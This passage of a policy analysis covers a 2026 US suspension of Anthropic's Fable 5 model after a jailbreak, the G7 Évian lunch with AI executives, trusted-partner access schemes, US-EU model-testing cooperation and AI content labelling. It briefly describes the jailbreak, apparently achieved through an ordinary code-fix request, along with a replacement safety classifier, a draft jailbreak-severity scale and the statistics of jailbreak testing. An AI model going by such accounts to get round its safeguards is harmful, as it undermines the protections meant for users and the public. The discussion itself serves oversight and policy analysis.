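The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests that look dangerous. It stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless programming work than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department had shut down a model whose original safeguards its own experts rated highly.

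Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, and to provide engineers to help with the tests. It committed to reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, providing computing power for government research and helping to write a voluntary industry standard. The company described some of this as a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

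With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone can find out about it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, since it seems to have needed only an ordinary request to fix some code. Governments could use such a scale to decide when to intervene, although the companies drafting it would have an interest in setting a high threshold.

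### A licensing system in practice?

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did this at the government's request and called it a "short-term step" that should not be the "long-term default". In Lee's view, the episode answered the question of whether Washington was singling out Anthropic or changing its policy for the whole industry (*The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, 2026).

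Critics with quite different politics agree with Lee's description. The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had actually created a mandatory system of approval before release. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework "voluntary" in name only. Transformer called it the worst version of a licensing regime, arbitrary and applied only after a model's release.

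"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of what happens to the most capable models. The administration can answer that no law obliges a developer to submit a model, that the executive order expressly rules out using section 3 to create such a duty, and that Fable 5 came back in less than three weeks. But a company that declines a request now knows it may get a letter like the one Anthropic received, backed by criminal penalties. Anthropic had announced plans to sell shares to the public, and a government that can switch off its main product is a serious risk to investors, so few companies will refuse under those conditions.

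It lacks the safeguards of an ordinary licensing system, though, in which an applicant can normally read the criteria, learn the reasons for a refusal and appeal. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The framework did not clarify the rules, as the administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it. Foreign customers are in a worse position than American developers, who can at least negotiate with the officials. A bank in Frankfurt cannot find out which abilities would lead Washington to restrict the next model, or how much warning it would get.

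## The leaders' lunch with AI executives on 17 June

Five days after the US order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sat opposite Donald Trump at lunch. The meal lasted more than two hours, according to five attendees cited in POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Its official theme was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". Reporters had to wait outside, so accounts of it come from speeches the companies released, later interviews and anonymous sources.

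### Who was at the table

The National counted 12 invited technology leaders. The names below come from its report, Chan's report, and a partial list that French officials gave the press on 12 June, which Reuters published in *Tech executives to attend G7 summit as leaders address AI, online safety*.

| Company | Country | Executive | AI business |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Sam Altman | General-purpose models |
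| Anthropic | United States | Dario Amodei | General-purpose models |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | Demis Hassabis | General-purpose models and scientific research |
| Meta | United States | Alexandr Wang | Models for its social networks and other products |
| Salesforce | United States | Marc Benioff | Software for sales and customer service |
| Mistral | France | Arthur Mensch | General-purpose models |
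| Cohere | Canada | Aidan Gomez | Models for businesses |
| Black Forest Labs | Germany | Robin Rombach | Image generation |
| Domyn | Italy | Uljan Sharka | Models for regulated industries |
| Sakana AI | Japan | Ren Ito | Research and models |
| Synthesia | United Kingdom | Victor Riparbelli | Video generation |
| Sarvam AI | India | Pratyush Kumar or Vivek Raghavan | Models for Indian languages |

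Reports disagree about who represented Sarvam. POLITICO counted 11 chief executives, perhaps leaving out Wang, who is Meta's chief AI officer rather than its chief executive.

Bertuzzi pointed out before the lunch that the United States had five companies and every other country on the list had one. Kirton wrote that the firms were world leaders in AI. That is true of the largest American ones, but it doesn't explain why a video company was there but a second French or Canadian developer was not. The more likely reason is diplomatic, since having a company from each G7 country let the United States' six partners take part as producers of AI as well as customers. Each partner also had a domestic firm that stood to gain or lose from a deal.

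Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and Macron between Amodei and Benioff, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). Trump had brought Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic. The G7 Research Group listed the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the OECD and the African Development Bank as participants.

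Outside the lunch, Macron met Amodei, Altman and Wang separately. Altman also met many of the leaders, who told him repeatedly that they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners.

The lunch had a precedent, though Axios called the scene historic. In 2011 another French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, invited internet executives to a formal session of the Deauville summit, when the group still included Russia and was called the G8. Kirton considers Évian the second such session in the group's history. The lunch differed from the G7's usual contact with business, in which an official group of employers' federations presents a long list of pre-negotiated recommendations. At Évian the host chose individual companies, and the only subject was AI. It was also new that the leaders' access to a product depended on a dispute between two of the people at the table.

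### Altman's international forum

Altman was the first executive to speak, an OpenAI official told Semafor (*AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026). His speech is the best documented of the lunch because OpenAI released excerpts, which AFP reported at length (*OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants*, The Star, 2026). He expected systems of "astonishing power" within a year or two and compared their likely effect to that of electricity. He told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He said technologists know a lot about AI but have no special wisdom about humanity, so democratic societies should make the rules.

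He proposed an international forum with three functions:

- It would set standards for testing AI models that all participants accept.
- It would provide expert, impartial analysis of what models can do and what risks they carry.
- It would give governments a place to cooperate.

Common standards would make results comparable. A developer can report that its safeguards stop 99 percent of attacks, but the figure means little unless other developers' safeguards are tested against the same attacks. Impartial analysis would have been useful that week, because Washington and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was and no neutral body could examine it and publish an answer. A standing forum would also have given the allies a more suitable place than a summit dinner to question the order.

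None of the three functions would let the forum block a model's release or overrule a government that restricts one. Altman accepted this for OpenAI, telling the leaders that the company would follow American law while respecting the sovereignty of the other democracies present. The United States could therefore have joined the forum, received a reassuring report on Fable 5 and kept the order in force.

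Carney likened the idea to the Financial Stability Board, according to the same OpenAI official. The leaders of the G20, a larger group of major economies, created that board after the 2008 financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, who agree on standards and review each other's progress. The standards become legally binding only when national authorities put them into their own rules. An AI forum on this model could begin without a treaty, which would suit Washington, but it would depend on each government's willingness to adopt the standards at home.

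Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters afterwards that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a forum for democracies. According to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), he also said that the United States would lead the process and that agreed standards could help other countries keep their access to frontier models. Neither point was in the published excerpts of Altman's speech.

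Altman adopted both points in a Financial Times article on 1 July. He now wanted a "US-led international forum" that would make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This would be a much more ambitious body than a forum that only publishes tests, which a country could ignore. Countries would think hard before leaving a forum that controls their supply of models. OpenAI would benefit too, since the members would be a ready-made group of approved customers.

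### What the other executives wanted

Amodei told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Axios explained that he meant democracies should stay united against authoritarian governments. Most of what is known about his proposals comes from unnamed people, who told reporters that he wanted coordinated limits on chip exports to China and a shared system for controlling access to the most powerful models, according to Quartz (2026). He also raised the use of AI in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence operations.

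His position was broadly consistent with his company's fight against an American export control. Anthropic had already accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models. A shared system of access would have replaced a sudden order from one country with rules that several countries had agreed in advance.

Hassabis also wanted American leadership, calling for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally work closely with other democracies. He said at the lunch that people would look back on this period as the "foothills of the singularity", a term for a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that nobody can predict what follows. Two people told CNBC that Amodei and Hassabis both called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). The three largest labs therefore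 nearly agreed, although Hassabis is the only one quoted as mentioning American leadership at the lunch.

Companies from outside the United States were divided. Gomez, of Cohere, told Chan that the leaders and executives had discussed several proposals and that "the consensus was we need something". He had argued at the lunch that the G7 should produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. Chan took this as a reference to the United States and China being the only two major AI powers. Gomez's argument also supported investing in developers outside the United States, such as Cohere.

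Riparbelli, of Synthesia, thought standards would probably have the "highest impact" and would be the easiest to agree on. Sharka, who runs Domyn, was unusually sympathetic to Washington. He said officials had been "pushed and forced to take action" by the way Anthropic advertised its models' ability to find software flaws.

Mensch, of Mistral, was the most sceptical. He warned that American companies could make themselves unassailable abroad "by owning the standards and enforcing them". A test can favour the company that helped design it, for instance by measuring the safeguards that company already uses. Testing also costs small companies proportionately more. If required tests cost €10 million per model, a company with €10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, and one with €200 million would spend 5 percent. Mensch has an interest in resisting American standards, but his warning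 is sound.

Press accounts of the lunch do not quote Wang. Meta had no public position there on Altman's forum or on American leadership.

China came up several times, according to one participant's notes, partly because it has the energy supplies needed to train the largest models. On the day of the lunch, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global organisation for AI cooperation open to all countries, while the executives at Évian described a group of democracies.

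### The trusted partners scheme on 17 June

Altman's forum would take time to set up, and the allies wanted the American models back at once. The trusted partners scheme they had raised with Lutnick at Monday's dinner seemed likely to be quicker. The Financial Times reported the scheme first, and three diplomatic sources then described it to Reuters in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). A limited number of partners, which might be countries or companies, would be exempt from the ban on foreign users and could use frontier models from companies such as Anthropic.

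The scheme would have restored access that a few foreign organisations had before the order. Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in healthcare, communications, power and water, according to GMA News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a later version of the Reuters story. No European bank had received it. The scheme would have given the US government a say in choosing the users, whom Anthropic had previously chosen itself.

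Whether Washington would approve countries or companies was an important question to leave open. If it approved France as a whole, every French hospital and bank might qualify at once, including those with poor security, and American officials would have to rely on the French authorities to supervise them. If it approved companies one by one, it could check each of them, but small firms would probably wait longest. Either approach would need a rule for staff from countries outside the scheme, such as an Indian engineer at a French bank.

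The allies' main argument was that the best models would let their security teams find and repair flaws before Chinese hackers exploited them. That would protect Americans too, because American companies and armed forces share suppliers and networks with their allies. Before the lunch, Kirton made the related argument that the executives could tell Trump they could not keep American systems secure without help from trusted G7 friends.

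This argument is strongest for a small group of well-protected users and much weaker for public access to Fable 5. Each new user gives foreign intelligence services, the danger cited in Lutnick's letter, another account to steal or another employee to recruit. A power company that uses Mythos to check its own software probably adds more security than it loses.

Most of the detail about the scheme came from people whom reporters did not name. Officials speaking openly were vaguer:

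| Question | Unnamed sources | Officials speaking openly |
|---|---|---|
| Who would qualify? | A limited number of countries or companies | The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said Europe was a trusted partner |
| What would they get? | US frontier models, with an exemption from the ban | Macron expected progress on wider access in the coming weeks |
| Why should Washington agree? | Allies could strengthen their defences against rivals such as China | Macron said nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment |
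| What was the US answer? | Lutnick had discussed the idea at the dinner | The White House said it had "an open line of communication with our allies" |

Macron's remarks in the table come from Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. In its statement, the White House also said the administration remained committed to dealing with the national security concerns about Anthropic's model. It did not accept or reject the scheme.

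The scheme was less advanced than headlines about G7 leaders discussing it suggest. The Next Web described the talks at the dinner as exploratory and noted that country representatives, not leaders, had held them. Mensch said that the suspension of Anthropic's models "wasn't addressed head-on" at the lunch, and that the conversation was about how much countries depend on each other's supply chains. Bloomberg, however, reported that Macron led talks with leaders and executives on using trusted partners. Both accounts could be right if people discussed future access without confronting Trump about the order.

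By the end of the day, the governments had not decided who would choose the partners, which models the scheme would cover, or what conditions users would have to accept. The leaders issued no joint declaration on access, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026).

Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* compared the scheme to American policy on advanced chips, under which the government decides who may buy them and on what terms. It warned that the scheme would rank allies by how far the United States trusted them. A partner that Washington can remove from the list has reason to avoid quarrelling with it over other subjects, such as trade. The scheme would have eased the immediate shortage of models but made allies' dependence on the United States more formal.

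### Merz, Carney and Trump

Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said on the record that Europe had to catch up and that he also hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with the US government, because the technology's potential "should be available for all countries". Taken literally, this was a request for more than the trusted partners scheme, which would have excluded most countries. But the Europeans avoided a public argument, including von der Leyen, whose speech at the lunch was about partnership.

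Quartz reported that Carney was open to the United States leading the work on standards. On the way to Évian, he had advised countries to diversify their suppliers. The two positions are compatible, because Canada could help write standards in an American-led forum and still pay for an alternative to American models. But his position at the lunch is known only second-hand, and the comparison with the Financial Stability Board came from OpenAI, which had proposed the forum.

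Trump was cheerful and non-committal. At the table he talked about an uncle who had been an MIT engineer and about the ceasefire with Iran. Afterwards he called the meeting "great" and said the talks with Anthropic were "going fine". At his press conference he said AI was "going to be the biggest thing ever". He added that it could be good or bad and needed care, and that the United States was ahead of China.

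He did not commit his government to a forum or to sharing models in any of those remarks. Axios reported that he and his officials discussed a US-led effort to coordinate standards, but Lehane, a company executive, was the one who described American leadership in public. In February the administration had told the Delhi summit that it rejected global governance of AI. It might take a different view of a forum that it led, but no American official said so in public that day.

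### Companies and their own oversight

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were all asking governments for rules that their own companies would have to follow, but they also had commercial reasons to ask. A company that sells the same model in 50 countries would rather pass one set of tests than 50. The cost of complying can protect large companies from smaller rivals, as Al Majalla pointed out. And if the standards cover only technical matters, governments can appear to be supervising AI while the companies carry on much as before.

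That last criticism is from *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), published by Brookings, a Washington think tank that receives donations from Google and Meta. The paper still recommended that the G7 accept the companies' offer, provided that governments and civil society helped write the standards and that the standards were enforceable. It also recommended that the standards cover how AI companies treat competitors and customers, with audits to check compliance.

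Its examples come from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and a country that ignores them risks being blacklisted, which makes banks wary of dealing with it. National regulators enforce the capital rules that the Basel Committee wrote after the 2008 crisis. (Brookings dates the committee to that crisis, but central bankers founded it in 1974.) In both cases, experts wrote the standards and public authorities created consequences for ignoring them. Experts also wrote the G7's existing code for AI developers, from the Hiroshima process, but public authorities have not created consequences for ignoring it.

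The companies' defenders reply that governments know too little to do the job alone. Kirton wrote that no G7 leader is an expert on AI, that all know very little about recent developments, and that the Mythos model's abilities shocked them. The companies also see what a model can do months before anyone else.

This is a good reason to question the companies closely, but a weak one for letting them help decide what counts as safe. The leaders' knowledge matters less than that of their agencies, and the British and American testing institutes had already spent a long time attacking Fable 5 before its release. Those institutes need the companies to provide early access to models, computing power and engineers who can explain how the safeguards work, but the companies can provide all of that without having a vote on the standard.

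The dispute over Fable 5 supports such a division of labour. Anthropic knew the most about the jailbreak but also had the most to lose from the order, so outsiders could not take its word that the problem was minor. An independent body could have compared Fable 5 with rival models in June. Anthropic would have supplied the model, and governments would have decided how to respond to the result.

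## Von der Leyen's proposal for a US-Europe AI partnership

Ursula von der Leyen presented her proposal in three stages. On 15 June, as the summit opened, she made a statement to the press with António Costa beside her. On 17 June she spoke at the lunch, in front of Donald Trump and the AI executives, then posted a short version on X.

In *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa at the G7* (2026), von der Leyen addressed the whole G7 and called cooperation between G7 countries on testing "paramount". At the lunch she spoke of a partnership between only the United States and the EU. The change probably reflects the talks on trusted partners that had begun at Monday's dinner, since only Washington could restore access to the American models. A US-EU partnership would also leave out Britain and its AI Security Institute.

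Headline writers supplied the word "alliance", which does not appear in the statement of 15 June. Hürriyet Daily News quoted von der Leyen at the lunch as wanting "strong partners", and POLITICO quoted her as saying that Europe and the US "should work together on AI". Allies normally owe each other something, such as help in an attack. Von der Leyen offered cooperation and asked for it in return, but her proposal would not have bound either side.

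Reporters quoted only parts of the lunch speech. The fullest account, from the Greek news outlet To Manifesto, is in rough English translation. It seems to combine two occasions, because it includes remarks about AI gigafactories and avoiding isolation that the Ukrainian news agency UNN had already reported on 15 June, in *EU to develop its own AI infrastructure*. It still gives the most detailed version of von der Leyen's three priorities.

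### The three priorities

Von der Leyen's first priority was deeper cooperation in critical sectors. She wanted the US and Europe to lead in using AI in health care and industry, with their best laboratories working together, and said Europe was ready to "invest together". To Manifesto's account gives no sum or deadline and doesn't name any laboratories.

Much of this needs no new agreement. A German machine-builder can already hire an American AI company, and a Paris hospital can run a trial with a university in Boston. But neither can be sure that the model it starts with will still be available when it finishes. Such joint work depends on secure access to models, because a hospital that builds a tool for reading scans has to test it with a particular model and test it again if the model changes.

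Her second priority was to prepare for a time when "machines will be better at almost everything". She wanted protection against "malicious designers", presumably people who build AI systems to do harm, and wanted Western technology to power robots and drones. China makes most of the world's small drones, so she probably had security in mind as well as industry.

Evidence supports her sense of urgency. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's finding that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, capacity would grow between 11-fold and 64-fold in two years, about the time the EU takes to pass a major law. But von der Leyen's second priority is more a worry than a plan. The AI Act does not cover purely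 military systems, so the AI Office could not test the software in an army's drones. In September she went further and called for pacing frontier models (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

The third priority, safety testing, is the most practical. Von der Leyen said the United States had put its commerce secretary in charge of voluntary checks on new models, and that the EU had similar aims backed by law. She wanted to combine the two so that people and companies could safely use the best models. Payne and Brice reported that she also praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. Lutnick had sent his letter to Anthropic five days earlier.

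### How planes get certified, and why models are different

At the lunch, von der Leyen compared AI with aviation. "We test planes before flying them," she said, adding that the United States and the EU led the world in aviation safety and could lead in AI too.

The two sides do have a working system for aircraft, based on an agreement they signed in 2008 that took effect in 2011. When Airbus designs a new airliner, the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) checks the design and issues a type certificate. Airbus then applies to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which accepts much of the European work and concentrates on new features and points where American rules differ before issuing its own certificate. For a Boeing aircraft, the FAA certifies the design first.

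Each regulator can still refuse to accept the other's decision, which is why the system survived the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. After two crashes killed 346 people, EASA grounded the plane in March 2019, a day before the FAA did. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but EASA did its own review and waited until January 2021.

AI has few of the things that make this possible.

| | Airliner | Frontier model in June 2026 |
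|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Type certificate | None required by the AI Act or the US voluntary framework |
| Pass mark | Detailed rules, such as a wing that withstands 1.5 times the highest expected load | Largely set by the developers |
| Later changes | The regulator must approve significant design changes | The developer can change the model or its safeguards |
| Main danger in tests | Faults, weather and human error | People deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards |

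The biggest problem with von der Leyen's proposal to connect the EU and US approval systems is that neither side has one that certifies frontier models. In aviation, the FAA can recognise EASA's certificate because EASA issues one. The EU's AI Act leaves most of the assessment of a model to its developer.

Her other comparison, with medical devices, is less encouraging. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise some of each other's assessments of devices, but that part of the agreement never worked in practice, so a company that sells pacemakers in both markets still has to satisfy two regulatory systems.

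Aviation regulators have difficulties too. According to notes from their 2025 conference, current ways of working are "not fit to manage the complexity of tomorrow" (EASA, 2025). A speaker argued that certification can't take longer than it does now, even though aircraft are becoming more complex. On 18 June, the day after von der Leyen's speech, EASA and the FAA renewed their commitment to cooperate (FAA, 2026).

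An aviation certificate also doesn't guarantee supply. In May 2025, Washington suspended licences for American jet-engine technology bound for the Chinese aircraft maker COMAC over a dispute about trade, not safety. It restored them that July. Similarly, an AI model could pass every test in Brussels and Washington and still be subject to export controls.

The comparison is still useful as an aim. Regulators came to trust each other's engineers only after decades of work and some accidents. AI testers could start building that trust now by running the same tests and comparing results, without waiting for a certificate.

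### What makes up 70 percent?

Von der Leyen also argued that the United States and the EU should lead because together they account for 70 percent of the market. Reports differ on which market she meant. To Manifesto has "the global market", and ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus* reports that her X post referred to "the world market". Other reports took it to mean the AI market. Three possible measures give different totals for the combined US and EU share.

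| Measure | US | EU | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| World economic output | About 26% | About 18% | About 44% |
| Data-centre capacity | 42% | 20% | 62% |
| Computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers | About 75% | At most 10% | 75–85% |

The data-centre figures come from the Commission's impact assessment, and the supercomputer shares from the UN panel, as reported by Tanner and colleagues. The panel gives China about 15 percent, which leaves 10 percent for the EU and the rest of the world. Osmonbekov's *‘Making China the elephant in the room’* (2026) similarly reports that the United States and China control 90 percent of global computing power.

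None of these measures gives 70 percent, so the figure may count spending on AI products or the sales of AI companies. If it counts spending, it supports her point that Europe is a valuable customer, but it is much weaker evidence of Europe's ability to lead. Adding the two sides together also hides how unequal they are. On the UN figures, the EU has at most 10 of the pair's 85 percentage points of supercomputing power, or 12 percent.

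Von der Leyen said the United States and Europe had "complementary strengths", The National reports. The United States had frontier models with unprecedented capabilities, she said, while the EU had a "vibrant innovators ecosystem" and was becoming a leading market for industrial AI. In this description, the US sells frontier models and the EU buys them. Both gain from the trade, but the US can find other customers more easily than the EU can find another supplier. Osmonbekov also reports that nearly eight in ten AI companies founded in G7 countries in the previous year were American.

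Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Osmonbekov that the dominance of the United States and China left "not much space for other G7 economies to play a driving role". This underrates Europe a little, because chipmakers depend on ASML's machines and European factories have engineering data that American developers would like to use. Von der Leyen could have offered either in a bargain, but in the reported passages she appealed to mutual interest.

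### What a testing agreement would need

The EU's AI Office would need an American counterpart. The obvious choice is CAISI, the testing centre in Lutnick's Commerce Department, which has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. But Trump's executive order gave the lead on early access to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and only a consultative role to NIST, the standards institute to which CAISI belongs. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the new framework will connect to CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them. Von der Leyen described the commerce secretary as leading the checks, which fits CAISI's agreements better than it fits the order.

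The order doesn't mention testing directly, either, and the only purpose it gives for early access is deciding whether a model is covered. The AI Act covers a wider range of harms. A US-EU agreement could begin with the dangers both sides already take seriously, such as hacking and help with biological weapons.

The testers would also have to agree on how many jailbreak attempts to make. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A laboratory that makes 200 independent attempts has an 82 percent chance of seeing none succeed, while one that makes 2,000 has a 14 percent chance. The two would probably report opposite results for the same model. The laboratories would also need to test the same version of the model with the same safeguards switched on.

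Sharing the work would help the EU more than the United States. If the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit each worked 1,600 hours a year, a single test of 5,000 hours would take nearly 9 percent of their time. The AI Office could instead count a CAISI test towards the evaluation that the AI Act requires, and spend its own hours on what CAISI had not tested. Developers would like this too, since they would repeat less of the work.

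But American companies give CAISI access voluntarily, and they might show it less if it passed everything it found to the European Commission, which can fine them up to 3 percent of their turnover. An agreement would have to specify which results the Commission could use in an investigation and which it could use only to improve its own tests.

Secrecy makes this harder. The executive order calls for a classified process, because a detailed account of how a model attacks a bank would help people who want to attack one. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting classified information since 2007, which they could build on. The AI Office's testers, and any of its outside experts who saw the results, would still need security clearances and secure computers. The Commission would also struggle to base a fine on a classified American report, since the company could demand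 to see the evidence.

#### Access for testers and users

The order of 12 June would have shut out the AI Office's evaluators because they are foreign nationals. A testing agreement would need at least to exempt them. *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, from the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, argues that security researchers need open access to new models to find their weaknesses. Hürriyet Daily News reported that before the shutdown the EU had been negotiating access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, Enisa, and that Enisa officials were due to join a meeting with Anthropic in San Francisco on 18 June.

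Ordinary users would need stronger promises. The United States could agree to give notice before a cut-off, explain its reasons to European officials, and let hospitals and security teams keep using a model while the two sides talked. It would surely keep the right to act at once in an emergency, as aviation regulators do, but a month's notice in every other case would give a hospital time to install a substitute.

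The promise would also have to cover the whole EU. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules on exports of AI chips and model weights that gave the most favourable treatment to 18 allies, only ten of them EU members. Poland and Portugal were among the EU members left out. The Trump administration withdrew the rules that May, but they showed that Washington doesn't necessarily treat the EU as one partner. The ranking of allies that Al Majalla warned about could therefore divide EU members.

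#### Who could sign for the EU

Von der Leyen could propose a partnership, but she could not conclude a binding one by herself. In 1991 the Commission signed an agreement on its own with the United States on cooperation between competition authorities, including exchanging information. France challenged the agreement in the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 1994 that the Commission had no power to conclude it. The Council had to approve the agreement the following year.

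A binding AI agreement would follow the same route. The Council would authorise talks and approve the result, and the European Parliament might also have to consent. Member states remain responsible for national security, so their governments would have to agree to anything involving their intelligence services. The AI Office and CAISI could exchange test methods more informally, as they had agreed to do under the old Trade and Technology Council, but that would not bind the Commerce Department if it wanted to restrict another model.

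### Asking for access while building barriers

American officials had wanted a partnership with Europe before von der Leyen proposed one, though on different terms. On 5 June Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, said he was concerned that Europe was trying to "decouple" from American technology, according to Dawn's *Envoy warns EU to side with US in ‘AI war’ with China* (2026). He argued that Europe was too far behind to catch up alone but "can catch up by partnering with the United States". Puzder wanted Europe to help the United States win, while von der Leyen spoke of "a common responsibility to lead".

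Puzder also linked access to regulation, saying in a CNBC interview reported by TechSpot that Europe would need American AI hardware and could not "overregulate" the companies that supplied it or hit them with huge fines. Trump was friendly after the lunch, but he did not take up von der Leyen's offer in his reported remarks.

The sharpest complaint came from American business groups, who said Europe wanted American technology while making it harder for American companies to sell there. They objected to the Tech Sovereignty package, which the Commission had presented two weeks before the lunch. Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce on the day the summit opened, said that the cloud and AI bill "effectively ring-fences EU public procurement around provider nationality". They wanted Europe to judge suppliers by the control they offer customers, not by where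 they are headquartered. In *Tech Sovereignty Package*, AmCham EU, which speaks for American companies in Europe, welcomed the energy measures but called the package a "risky gamble" for digital competitiveness.

*The Case Against the EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that Europe's main problem is weak productivity growth and that protectionism would make it worse by slowing the adoption of digital tools. This objection appeals to a goal von der Leyen herself had endorsed on 15 June, when she said the G7 had to "win the battle of adoption".

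She answered that Europe wanted "our own AI future, not in isolation" but with trusted partners. The Commission had been blunter in May, before it published the package. "It's not about the United States, it's about Europe," its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission warns Trump administration* (2026).

The two policies are more compatible than the critics acknowledge. The bill's strictest rules apply to cloud services for sensitive public work, while von der Leyen was asking for access to models, mostly for people and companies. A French bank could use an American model under both policies. The critics' case is stronger on public contracts, where the bill's preference for value added in the EU would disadvantage American AI companies. But the US government had just barred all foreign customers from two American AI products, which restricts access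 much more than a procurement preference would.

GMF points out that Trump will have left office before many of the package's measures are due to take effect. Europe needs American models now and hopes to have more of its own in the 2030s, so it makes sense to seek access while building capacity. But cheap, reliable access could weaken the political will to pay for that capacity.

European politicians disagreed about how much to trust Washington. Merz hoped for close coordination, but French prime minister Lecornu said that week that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners", as quoted by ICTbusiness. MEP Benifei told Bertuzzi that Europe should cooperate with the United States and Canada, but "from a position of strength".

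Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Osmonbekov that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" by the order, and that it opened an era of using American AI as a weapon against allies. Von der Leyen avoided being so direct in front of Trump. That kept the lunch friendly, but it also meant that her reported remarks asked for safe use of the best models without asking Washington to promise not to cut off access again.

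Soon afterwards, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership, at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, as Tanner and colleagues report. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined individually at the same time. The declaration they endorsed is non-binding and concerns supply chains, so the AI Office still had no agreement with the United States on testing models.

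## Macron's call for international AI regulation

At his closing press conference, straight after the AI lunch, Macron said the need for regulation had "become clear today" and the work had to be international (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). Von der Leyen had just asked for a partnership between the United States and the EU, but Macron wanted a larger group of democracies to act together.

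Macron raised the ideas of labelling AI-generated content, tightening control of frontier models, and creating a cooperation platform on which governments would set common standards. The EU already had a law on labelling, but the platform had no members, budget or rules.

### Labels and the harm to democracy

Macron said that several leaders had emphasized marking AI content and that he would push for action at the European level because of the effect "on our democracies". His opening statement did not name any particular harm.

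Macron had been more specific in December 2025, when he told readers of the Marseille newspaper La Provence about an AI-made video, styled as a news report, that announced a coup in France. An African head of state had written to ask him what was happening. The video drew about 13 million views on Facebook. Macron complained that Facebook's owner, Meta, had at first refused to remove it because it did not break the company's rules. The subject was also becoming urgent because France was due to elect his successor in April 2027.

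Labels are meant to counter this kind of deception. Developers can attach a signed record of which program made a file, or hide a pattern in the picture or sound that other software can detect. Taking a screenshot removes the record. The hidden pattern lasts longer, but heavy editing can destroy it, and someone running a downloaded model may be able to switch it off. Labels therefore work best when people are not trying hard to deceive, and they work only if the platform shows them to viewers.

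Detecting unmarked fakes is harder. If 1 percent of 100,000 videos are AI-made, a detector that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the real ones would flag 950 fakes and 1,980 real videos. About two-thirds of its warnings would be false, which is a good argument for marking content when a program creates it.

The EU's AI Act was due to require such marks, and labels on deepfakes, from August. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures the largest platforms can take to reduce risks. Macron could still have pushed to require platforms to keep and display the marks, which would have helped with the coup video.

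#### Does AI-made disinformation work?

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British general election of 2024 and 11 during that summer's European and French elections. They found no evidence that any had changed a result. But video generators have improved greatly since then, and the count of viral fakes doesn't include private conversations with chatbots.

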